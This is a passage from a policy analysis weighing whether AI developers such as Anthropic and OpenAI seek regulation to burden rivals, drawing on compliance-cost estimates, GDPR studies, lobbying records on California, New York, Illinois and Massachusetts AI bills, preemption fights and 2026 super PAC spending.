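The published estimates of compliance costs mostly concern other kinds of AI law. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, estimates in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over ten years. AEI produced these figures by asking four language models, and it acknowledges that their estimates varied widely.

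None of these figures is an estimate of what SB 53 costs a frontier developer. If anything, they suggest that the invented $20 million a year is high. The content of the law suggests the same. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, although some reported less than others. A developer can meet the publication duty for a new model through its "system card" or "model card", a technical description that many companies already release. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also concludes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. Brookings receives funding from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, but a group that wants stricter rules agrees that the law demands little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) complains that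 a developer could comply by publishing a statement that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks.

A low cost supports the accusation in one way, because the sponsor needs only a small benefit to come out ahead, as the last row of the table shows. But a rule that costs the sponsor's large rivals equally little is unlikely to drive any of them out of the market. The penalties are small too. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company took in the equivalent of the maximum fine for one violation about every eight minutes.

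The company most likely to lose from SB 53 is a large developer that had done little safety work or had kept it private. Its competitors might benefit slightly if it had to spend more on compliance, but making such a company report its safety work was also the law's stated purpose.

### Other ways to profit

A rule can cost closed and open-weight developers very different amounts. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do neither. A law that required monitoring or recall would therefore cost a closed developer little and might make open release impossible. SB 53 does not require developers to be able to recall a model. Vipra and Korinek found strong competition among models somewhat behind the frontier, many of them open-source, and thought that these models eased market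 concentration but added safety risks. Free models also limit what closed developers can charge, so closed developers could gain much more from their removal than from any difference in paperwork.

Companies can also profit from control over standards. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". A company whose methods become the consensus does not have to change anything, while others may have to rebuild their procedures. The advantage is modest under SB 53, because developers must describe their approach to those practices but do not have to adopt any particular one.

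A law that capped developers' liability for an AI catastrophe might save them many times what they spend on complying with it. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic has warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from such a catastrophe. SB 53 contains no liability cap. The law firm Latham & Watkins observes in *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* that the law does not make developers liable for downstream harm, but it also leaves their duties under other laws in place.

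A single national rule could save a developer money even if it harmed no competitor. If five state laws each cost a developer $20 million a year, replacing them with one national law that also cost $20 million would save it $80 million a year. The real saving would probably be smaller. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the frontier AI bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts share their main priorities, so a developer could reuse much of its compliance work across states.

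The saving would be larger if the national law were weaker than the state laws it replaced. Americans for Responsible Innovation contrasts SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, which, as legislators passed it, required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A company that wanted SB 53 to become the national standard and preempt stricter state laws could profit by escaping those duties. Investigating this kind of gain requires comparing the national proposal with the state laws rather than with no regulation. Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that Anthropic asked Congress in June 2026 to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

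A company can also benefit from endorsing a rule whether or not it passes. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, argues that supporting SB 53 helps Anthropic look trustworthy to a suspicious public. That benefit does not depend on the bill burdening anyone else. If a rule makes customers trust AI more, the whole industry may sell more. Salop and Scheffman noted that when a costly measure also increases demand, consumers can end up better off even at a higher price.

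### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

The best-studied recent case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law the European Union began enforcing on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) followed more than 27,000 websites through that year. Their software visited each site as if from France and recorded which outside companies the site used for services such as advertising and audience measurement.

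One week after enforcement began, the sites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers, and the supplier market was 17% more concentrated. Sites tended to keep the largest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018, both overall figures had returned to their earlier levels. But in advertising, which regulators watched most closely, concentration rose by 25.3% in the first week and was still 6.3% above its earlier level at the end of the year.

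The short-term result is more reliable because three-quarters of the fall in supplier use came within two days around the deadline. Over several months, other changes in a growing industry could have affected the figures, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group. The recovery may also reflect weak enforcement, because regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020. The researchers did not observe prices, so they could not tell whether the largest suppliers used their stronger position to charge more.

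A second study, *European privacy law and global markets for data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. Google gained market share while most of its competitors lost it. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) compared the profits of companies more and less exposed to European markets, before and after 2018. Exposed companies lost 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales on average. Small technology companies lost almost twice the average share of profits, while large ones were relatively unaffected. This is strong evidence of an unequal burden, but it does not show that the large companies' profits grew.

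*A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation* (Yun, 2024) reviewed 31 studies and concluded that the GDPR had modestly improved privacy but reduced start-up activity and increased market concentration. *Data rule hanging over platform competition* (Yang, 2025) found that the law instead reduced concentration among social media companies up to 2020, after which the effect became very weak. CNIL (2025), the French privacy regulator, warns that much of the research concerns online advertising, which depends unusually heavily on personal data, so applying its results elsewhere would overstate the costs. CNIL enforces the law and so has an interest in defending it, but the warning is reasonable.

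The GDPR's history is a limited guide to who would profit from California's SB 53. Under the GDPR, websites dropped small suppliers partly because the websites themselves risked fines if they shared data unlawfully. A business that buys access to an AI model has no duties under SB 53, so the law gives it little reason to avoid a small developer. The GDPR also has no equivalent to SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Its history is a better guide to an AI law that covers companies of every size or holds customers responsible for the models they use.

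### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described how regulation might affect its business in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to prepare for selling shares to the public. In a passage that Lansing reproduces, the company told investors that the rules it advocates could increase its compliance burdens, limit its products or "otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors". It added that regulators had already used its safety disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less transparent competitors faced. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's further warning that its public positions could provoke "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

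Read literally, this statement contradicts the accusation that Anthropic wants regulation because it would slow its competitors more. The statement has some credibility because companies can face legal action for misleading investors. But a company preparing to sell shares has a strong reason to list anything that might go wrong, and Nolan counts about 94 pages of such risks in a filing of roughly 300. If Anthropic expected a rule to weaken its rivals, the risk section wouldn't show it, because Anthropic would have no reason to list that benefit as a risk. The quoted passages also don't estimate what any rule would cost.

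The filing does offer a reason why Anthropic might support a rule that reduced its profits. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. How much profit it would give up is less clear. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That might reassure prospective shareholders, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence of whether Anthropic expects to gain or lose from the rules it supports.

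## Checking what AI companies lobbied for

Lobbying leaves records, so it is easier to find out whether a company asked for a rule than whether it expects to profit from it. Each kind of record provides different information.

The most useful source is a letter from the company to a legislator or governor about a named bill. The letter is dated, so a reader can match it to the version of the bill at the time, and it usually gives the company's position, such as "oppose" or "support if amended". Testimony is just as useful when it concerns a specific bill, but Sam Altman's 2023 testimony did not.

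Federal lobbying reports list what a company spent in a quarter and which bills its lobbyists discussed, but not which side they took. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, Anthropic's spending rose from $180,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025. The article calls these monthly figures, but companies file the reports quarterly. The increase shows that Anthropic wanted more influence in Washington, but not what it wanted the influence for.

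Companies also lobby through trade associations. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024. A congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two European experts said that large members have more control over an association. A company can therefore praise a bill or stay silent about it while an association the company funds lobbies against it. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

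### The EU AI Act

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is an example. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, with its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. When lawmakers considered covering general-purpose models as well, OpenAI sent the Commission a paper arguing that GPT-3, its main model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. *Time* magazine obtained the paper and reported on it in June 2023. Until then, the public had heard only about the licensing that Altman had asked Congress for a month earlier. The two positions can be reconciled, since a company might want licences for powerful future models and light rules for the ones it already sells.

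Other developers also wanted less regulation. The European experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described attempts to widen the Act's open-source exemption and to raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. One described attempts to shift duties from companies that develop models to companies that use them, which would have raised costs for the developers' own customers.

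A newcomer can evidently seek favours from a legislature as readily as an incumbent. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, had been known as a critic of the technology industry. After joining the French start-up Mistral as a co-founder, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

Industry had much better access to officials than anyone else. One of the experts cited a count in which 77% of senior Commission members' registered meetings about AI in 2023 were with industry. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group concluded that companies had reduced their safety obligations and won exemptions for some of their main AI products.

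The companies did not get everything they wanted. The final Act regulates general-purpose models and puts extra duties on those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A later code of practice explains how developers can comply. Birhane and colleagues report that successive drafts weakened the code until its human rights protections were optional. Meta still refused to sign it in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

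In Europe, large developers mostly asked for weaker rules. The record as a whole counts against the idea that they wanted strict rules to shut out competitors.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first serious American test. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, two groups that campaign for AI safety laws. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down. The final version also required them to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

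Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, considers this to be light regulation. Salib, a law professor who is sceptical of AI regulation in general, points out that the developer chose the precautions, private parties could not sue and the bill capped the penalties. The sponsors also narrowed the bill in response to criticism, for example by excluding harm from information already available online.

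OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill. OpenAI wrote that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill might drive companies out of California. Meta objected that it would discourage the release of open models. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it as a threat to start-ups, although, as Salib notes, very few start-ups can spend $100 million on computing. Elon Musk, whose company xAI the bill would have covered, supported it.

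Anthropic's position changed during the summer. In July it told the legislature that it would support the bill if amended. It wanted to remove the state's power to penalise a developer for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. Developers would instead be liable after a catastrophe, and a court would consider how good their safety plan was. It also wanted to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. In August, legislators dropped the agency, limited what the attorney general could do before harm occurred and made other changes. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this.

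Lansing's claim that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047 is roughly right for July, when the company would not back the bill as written, but wrong for late August.

The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a risky setting. The threshold protected small companies, which makes the capture accusation harder to sustain, but it was also one of Newsom's reasons for rejecting the bill.

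Amodei explained the veto differently in a long post on X on 7 December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) printed a translation of the whole post in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). Amodei said Anthropic concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. He said Anthropic, with about 500 employees, didn't count as large, and that all the large companies hated the bill far more than they usually hated legislation.

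Amodei says he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafting alternative structures, discussing them with Wiener's team and writing most of the July letter. He also read public choice economics, the field Yandle's theory belongs to, to see whether claims of regulatory capture had merit. He decided that capture was real in some industries but that applying it to AI, as critics did, made essentially no sense. Anthropic then tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. He thinks this nearly worked, but the companies found even the amended bill too strict, and Anthropic refused to weaken it further. He also called Newsom to repeat Anthropic's support. He says one investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

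The letters are public, and they match this account. We have only Amodei's word for the phone call, the threats and the talks with other companies. His claim that the original bill could never have become law is impossible to test. It matters because it is his answer to people who accuse Anthropic of weakening bills. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, told the company not to "water down bills, as it has done in the past". Anthropic did get a weaker bill, but that bill did not become law either.

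Yandle would have predicted that failure, because SB 1047 had committed Baptists but almost no commercial support. The Arkansas churches were in much the same position when they campaigned without the liquor stores' money.

### The state bills of 2025 and 2026

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the duty of reasonable care and the mandatory audits, and kept mainly the publication and reporting requirements. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, before it passed. OpenAI did not endorse it, and in August had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they followed the EU's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. Amodei says Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for SB 53, and that Wiener had to compromise to get one more large company to be at least neutral.

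New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to Salib, it mainly required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and take "appropriate" precautions against disasters that would kill more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The state could seek fines of between $10 million and $30 million from companies that did not. Jack Clark of Anthropic said at the time that the bill looked too broad and that such fines could endanger smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result.

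Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires an independent audit of each large developer's safety practices every year and passed with broad support (Edinger 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took this as a sign that neither company expected compliance to be onerous. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July and said that Congress had not passed a similar law because many of its members were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He was accusing industry of capturing Congress to prevent regulation, the reverse of what Sacks alleged about the states.

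By then Anthropic wanted more than SB 53 required. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state governments, told WIRED that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. A Massachusetts senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with the other two companies over the proposal. Amodei lists Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic has promoted bills stronger than SB 53.

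The table gives each organisation's position on the five measures. "Unclear" means that there is no good evidence of a position of its own.

| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Massachusetts proposal (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Supported | Had doubts, then welcomed the signed version | Supported | Supported |
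| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought changes | Welcomed the signed version | Supported | Opposed or sought changes |
| Google | Opposed | Unclear; trade associations opposed | Unclear | Unclear | Opposed or sought changes |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after it was signed | Opposed through the AI Alliance | Unclear | Unclear |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised | Opposed | Unclear | Unclear |
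| Main safety groups | Sponsored | Sponsored | Supported | Supported | Unclear |

The safety groups' support was the most consistent. The Secure AI Project, for instance, backed SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, according to Transformer. OpenAI opposed a bill with a duty of care, accepted an annual audit and objected to evaluations three times a year. This is roughly how a company would behave if it judged each bill mainly by its cost. But political conditions also changed between 2024 and 2026, and once California and New York had passed their laws, opposing a similar one in Illinois would have saved a developer less.

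### Preemption

Companies that fail to stop state laws can ask Congress to override them. In 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, a slower and less certain route than a federal statute.

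The public argument for preemption is that fifty different laws would slow down an industry the country needs. Salib replied in June 2025 that no state yet had a law on catastrophic AI risk, so the first one could not conflict with any other. Salib also argued that other states would find it easier to copy a good law than to write their own, and the states that followed California largely copied its law. Salib expected no federal safety law during Trump's term, in which case a ban on state laws would have left the risk unregulated.

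OpenAI and Google both asked the White House in early 2025 for federal law to override state AI rules. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the same. Anthropic opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules, and Amodei says the company put substantial resources into fighting it and several later attempts to override state rules. But in 2026 Anthropic gave congressional offices a draft federal bill that would have overridden some state laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to revise the bill after the text leaked.

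Preemption has since become part of a larger bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft of September 2026 that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Each stronger state law increases what supporters of preemption must offer in return. Transformer quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project as saying that safety advocates would not accept "a weak deal on federal preemption".

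### The 2026 midterm elections

Much of the money in this dispute went to super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

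Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to it in February 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported, and Amodei gave $1 million himself. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that Anthropic had given millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. The condition has limited effect if the non-profit can spend other donors' money on elections.

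AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. The two large networks spent $50.7 million of that in the primaries. Sledge traced $21.3 million to a single contest, in which Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. This is the only race where the spending can be tied to a particular bill.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
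| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Alex Bores; about $15 million from Public First for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, from committees linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; $612,000 from the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules, against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
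| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

Most of these figures come from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, and those for New York come from Stan. The totals vary a little between trackers. Stan's two figures for the Bores race add up to about $23 million, more than Sledge found, and the range for South Carolina reflects a similar disagreement. White's headline figure of $250 million includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which accounts for most of it.

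Both networks did badly in close races, but those results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI safety laws. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of their success to anger about data centres. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Republicans whom either network supported would have struggled anyway. In New York, Leading the Future defeated its target, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

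Leading the Future spent little on close races after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White had earlier described a strategy of giving modest sums to candidates almost certain to win, which buys or rewards loyalty and makes a committee's success rate look better. Such spending is closer to ordinary lobbying than to an attempt to change who is elected, and it may still influence future votes on preemption.

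Election filings are a better record of who donated than of what the donors wanted, and some obscure the donors too. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarised Sledge's findings, reports that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The filings also record executives' donations separately from their company's. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit law while its president, Brockman, was personally funding a campaign to override state AI laws. Because the money was his own, this does not prove that OpenAI's endorsement was insincere, but a legislator who heard only the endorsement would have had an incomplete idea of what the company's leaders wanted.

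### Amodei's defence of Anthropic's record

Amodei wrote his December post to answer Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who had criticised Anthropic's lobbying. According to Amodei, Bullock argued that the company's actions on legislation had not matched what it advocated in public, and that it would not support strong rules in future. This is a Baptist's complaint, because it faults Anthropic for doing too little to get regulation, whereas Sacks accused the company of wanting too much.

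Amodei replied that Anthropic had always tried for the strongest law that could pass. In 2025 and 2026 that mostly meant defence: blocking preemption, funding opposition to Leading the Future and helping to pass a few state laws. He said that SB 53 had made it possible to pursue stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that Anthropic had played a key part in the Illinois law, which he called the strongest in the country. He also thought that safety advocates had helped to create the coalition that fought regulation for the next two years by promoting too strict a bill in 2024 and making it a partisan cause on social media.

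EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that the CEO conceded that the preemption language in the leaked federal draft was too broad and that he had not read the text himself. He described the draft as a hurried attempt to meet requests from congressional offices and a small part of the company's work.

The record supports Amodei on some points. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, when OpenAI did not, and it is on the stricter side in Massachusetts. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois law makes it harder to credit Anthropic with its passage, since by Amodei's own reasoning a bill needs the support of a large company besides Anthropic to pass. His defence of the leaked draft is weaker. A company that circulates legislative text is making a request, whether or not its chief executive has read the text, and this draft went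 further on preemption than Anthropic's public position.

Amodei also wrote that most of the work happened in private. If so, public records will give an incomplete picture of Anthropic's lobbying, and critics such as Bullock can't be blamed for judging the company by what they can see. Its future actions will be easier to check because Amodei promised that it would support mandatory tests and audits, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, waiting periods to slow AI systems' improvement of their successors, and federal rules that serve mainly as a minimum for the states. He conceded that the company has biases but asked advocates not to attribute every disagreement to them.

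### Two studies of industry influence

Case histories like these may be unrepresentative. Two groups of researchers have looked for patterns across the industry.

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They interviewed congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with Europeans, and none of the interviewees worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers asked what industry wanted, showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently.

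Interviewees mainly feared that industry would obtain weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had not yet made enough money from their products to need protecting. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter in an industry where a single training run may cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer, however, suggested that large companies may want to act as bootleggers by turning their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

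Agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider at all, came up as a method of influence in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, academic research in ten, and donations in only four.

These numbers count the interviews that raised a topic, so they don't measure how often companies did something. The researchers chose people partly through referrals, and showing them a list may have prompted some answers. The interviews also predate the fight over SB 1047, the first American state frontier AI law and the large super PACs. The argument that developers had nothing to protect has weakened as their revenue has grown. The study shows that well-placed observers in early 2024 worried much more about companies weakening rules than about companies using strict ones against rivals.

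Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the researchers had built up while discussing the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the time of three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. The researchers narrowed more than 24,000 search results to 181 suitable Reuters articles, then sampled the 75 from those.

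The most common mechanisms involved shaping public debate or evading existing law, such as privacy and copyright rules. The most frequent justification, in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

Two people read each of the 100 articles. Before comparing notes, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, at least one of the same mechanisms in another 44, and none of the same in the remaining 35. They settled the differences by discussion, as is normal, but so much initial disagreement suggests that other readers would have reached a different total. The choice of articles also had a large effect. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection and in 3% of the Reuters sample.

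The list of mechanisms is also broad, and includes ordinary lobbying, sponsoring events and exaggerating what a technology can do. An instance is therefore an attempt at influence that a journalist thought worth reporting, whether or not it changed any law. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their categories are also better suited to companies that resist regulation than to companies that ask for it. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 might count as lobbying, but the list offers no way to tell whether a company wanted a strict rule to burden its rivals or wanted the rule to work.

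### Which companies fit the bootlegger role

On SB 1047, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz cannot have been bootleggers, because all four opposed the bill. OpenAI's opposition is also the best evidence against the suspicion, raised by Altman's 2023 testimony, that the company wanted strict rules to protect it from competitors. SB 1047 would have imposed such rules only on well-funded developers. Anthropic supported the final bill, but it was then much smaller than Google or Meta, so the fixed costs would have been a greater burden for it. Musk is a slightly better candidate because he was in a bitter dispute with OpenAI, but the bill would have imposed the same duties on xAI.

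Anthropic fits the bootlegger role only loosely on SB 53, because it supported the bill but had little to gain from it beyond a better reputation. The same is true of Anthropic and OpenAI on the Illinois bill. Safety groups and these two market leaders backed it together, much like the coalitions Yandle described, but nobody has identified a competitor that its audits would seriously hurt.

Anthropic supports the Massachusetts proposal, a costly rule that two of its main rivals resist. Its support is consistent with either a strategy of raising rivals' costs or sincere concern about catastrophic risk. To establish the first motive, a critic would have to show that Anthropic already pays for comparable evaluations, or that the new ones would delay its rivals' products more than its own.

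Meta and Andreessen Horowitz do not fit the bootlegger role on any of the five state bills. Andreessen Horowitz fits it much better on preemption, as do Brockman and the other large donors to Leading the Future, because a federal law that cancelled state rules would save money for companies they own or invest in. Andreessen, who had warned in 2023 about a mixed coalition for AI regulation, was helping to fund this one against it in 2026. Preemption also has sincere supporters. Salib names Dean Ball, Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, who take catastrophic risk seriously but want Congress to deal with it, and calls them among the most intellectually honest people in the debate. They offer a public-spirited argument for a measure that would also make investors richer.

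## Reading a bill for provisions that favour its sponsor

A company's lobbying record shows which bills it supported, and the text of those bills can show what the company stood to gain. Yandle's short list of clues is a good place to start.

### Yandle's clues and their AI equivalents

The list comes from environmental law, where Yandle looked for rules that require a particular technology instead of limiting pollution, stricter terms for new plants than for old ones, grandfather clauses that exempt existing operations, and reviews that apply only to new plants. All of these protect companies already in business. In 1977, for example, Congress made every new coal-fired power station install scrubbers, expensive devices that clean its smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. A limit on emissions would have let power stations switch to low-sulphur coal from the West. Producers of high-sulphur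 coal in the East welcomed the scrubber rule, and so did most environmental groups.

An AI law could require a particular safety test, which would suit the companies that already run it. If the law instead set a level of safety, a newcomer could meet it in a cheaper way. Legislators could also favour established companies by making new developers get approval before training a model, or by exempting models already on the market.

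Three more kinds of clause belong on a list for AI, although Yandle did not name them.

| What to look for in an AI bill | Yandle's version | Who is likely to gain |
|---|---|---|
| A required test or safety method | A required technology | Companies that already use it |
| Approval for new developers | Stricter terms and reviews for new plants | Companies that already have approval or never needed it |
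| Exemptions for released models | Grandfather clauses | Companies with models on the market |
| A standards body staffed by large developers | None | Companies whose methods become the standard |
| Protection from lawsuits | None | Every developer the protection covers |
| Preemption of state laws | None | Every developer the state laws would have bound |

Required methods, approvals, exemptions for released models and standards bodies friendly to the sponsor can all burden rivals. Liability shields and preemption mainly reduce the sponsor's own duties, and usually those of its large competitors too. The fault in a bill full of such relief is weak regulation, not a barrier to entry. This distinction helps separate the accusations against AI companies. If Sacks is right that Anthropic wants regulation to shut out start-ups, Anthropic's bills should contain clauses that burden start-ups. If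 Yew and Judge are right that companies use safety work to avoid binding law, the companies' bills should contain clauses that reduce their own duties.

It also helps to notice which parts of a proposal its sponsor has worked out in detail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed federal framework specified preemption of state law far more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress enacted such a plan in stages, companies could get relief from state law years before the federal duties began to work.

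### The leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates disagreed, and most compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill then before Congress. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee in the House on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

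The FRONTIER Act is a useful comparison, though not an ideal law. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called an earlier version the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but thought Congress should not pass that version without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The draft can also be compared with Anthropic's own policy proposals. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft translated into legislative language the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) had published in June. Where the draft differs from the framework, the company had already described an alternative to what it was now circulating.

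### Who must comply

The draft sets a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations and a revenue test of $500 million, as Rijo reported in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026). The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so more models meet it, but the revenue test still exempts small companies. The June framework used the same two figures but would also have covered developers with less revenue if they spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

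The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as companies grow. Any developer above it must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and hire an auditor every year. The strictest duties start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over three years. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $5 billion about every four weeks.

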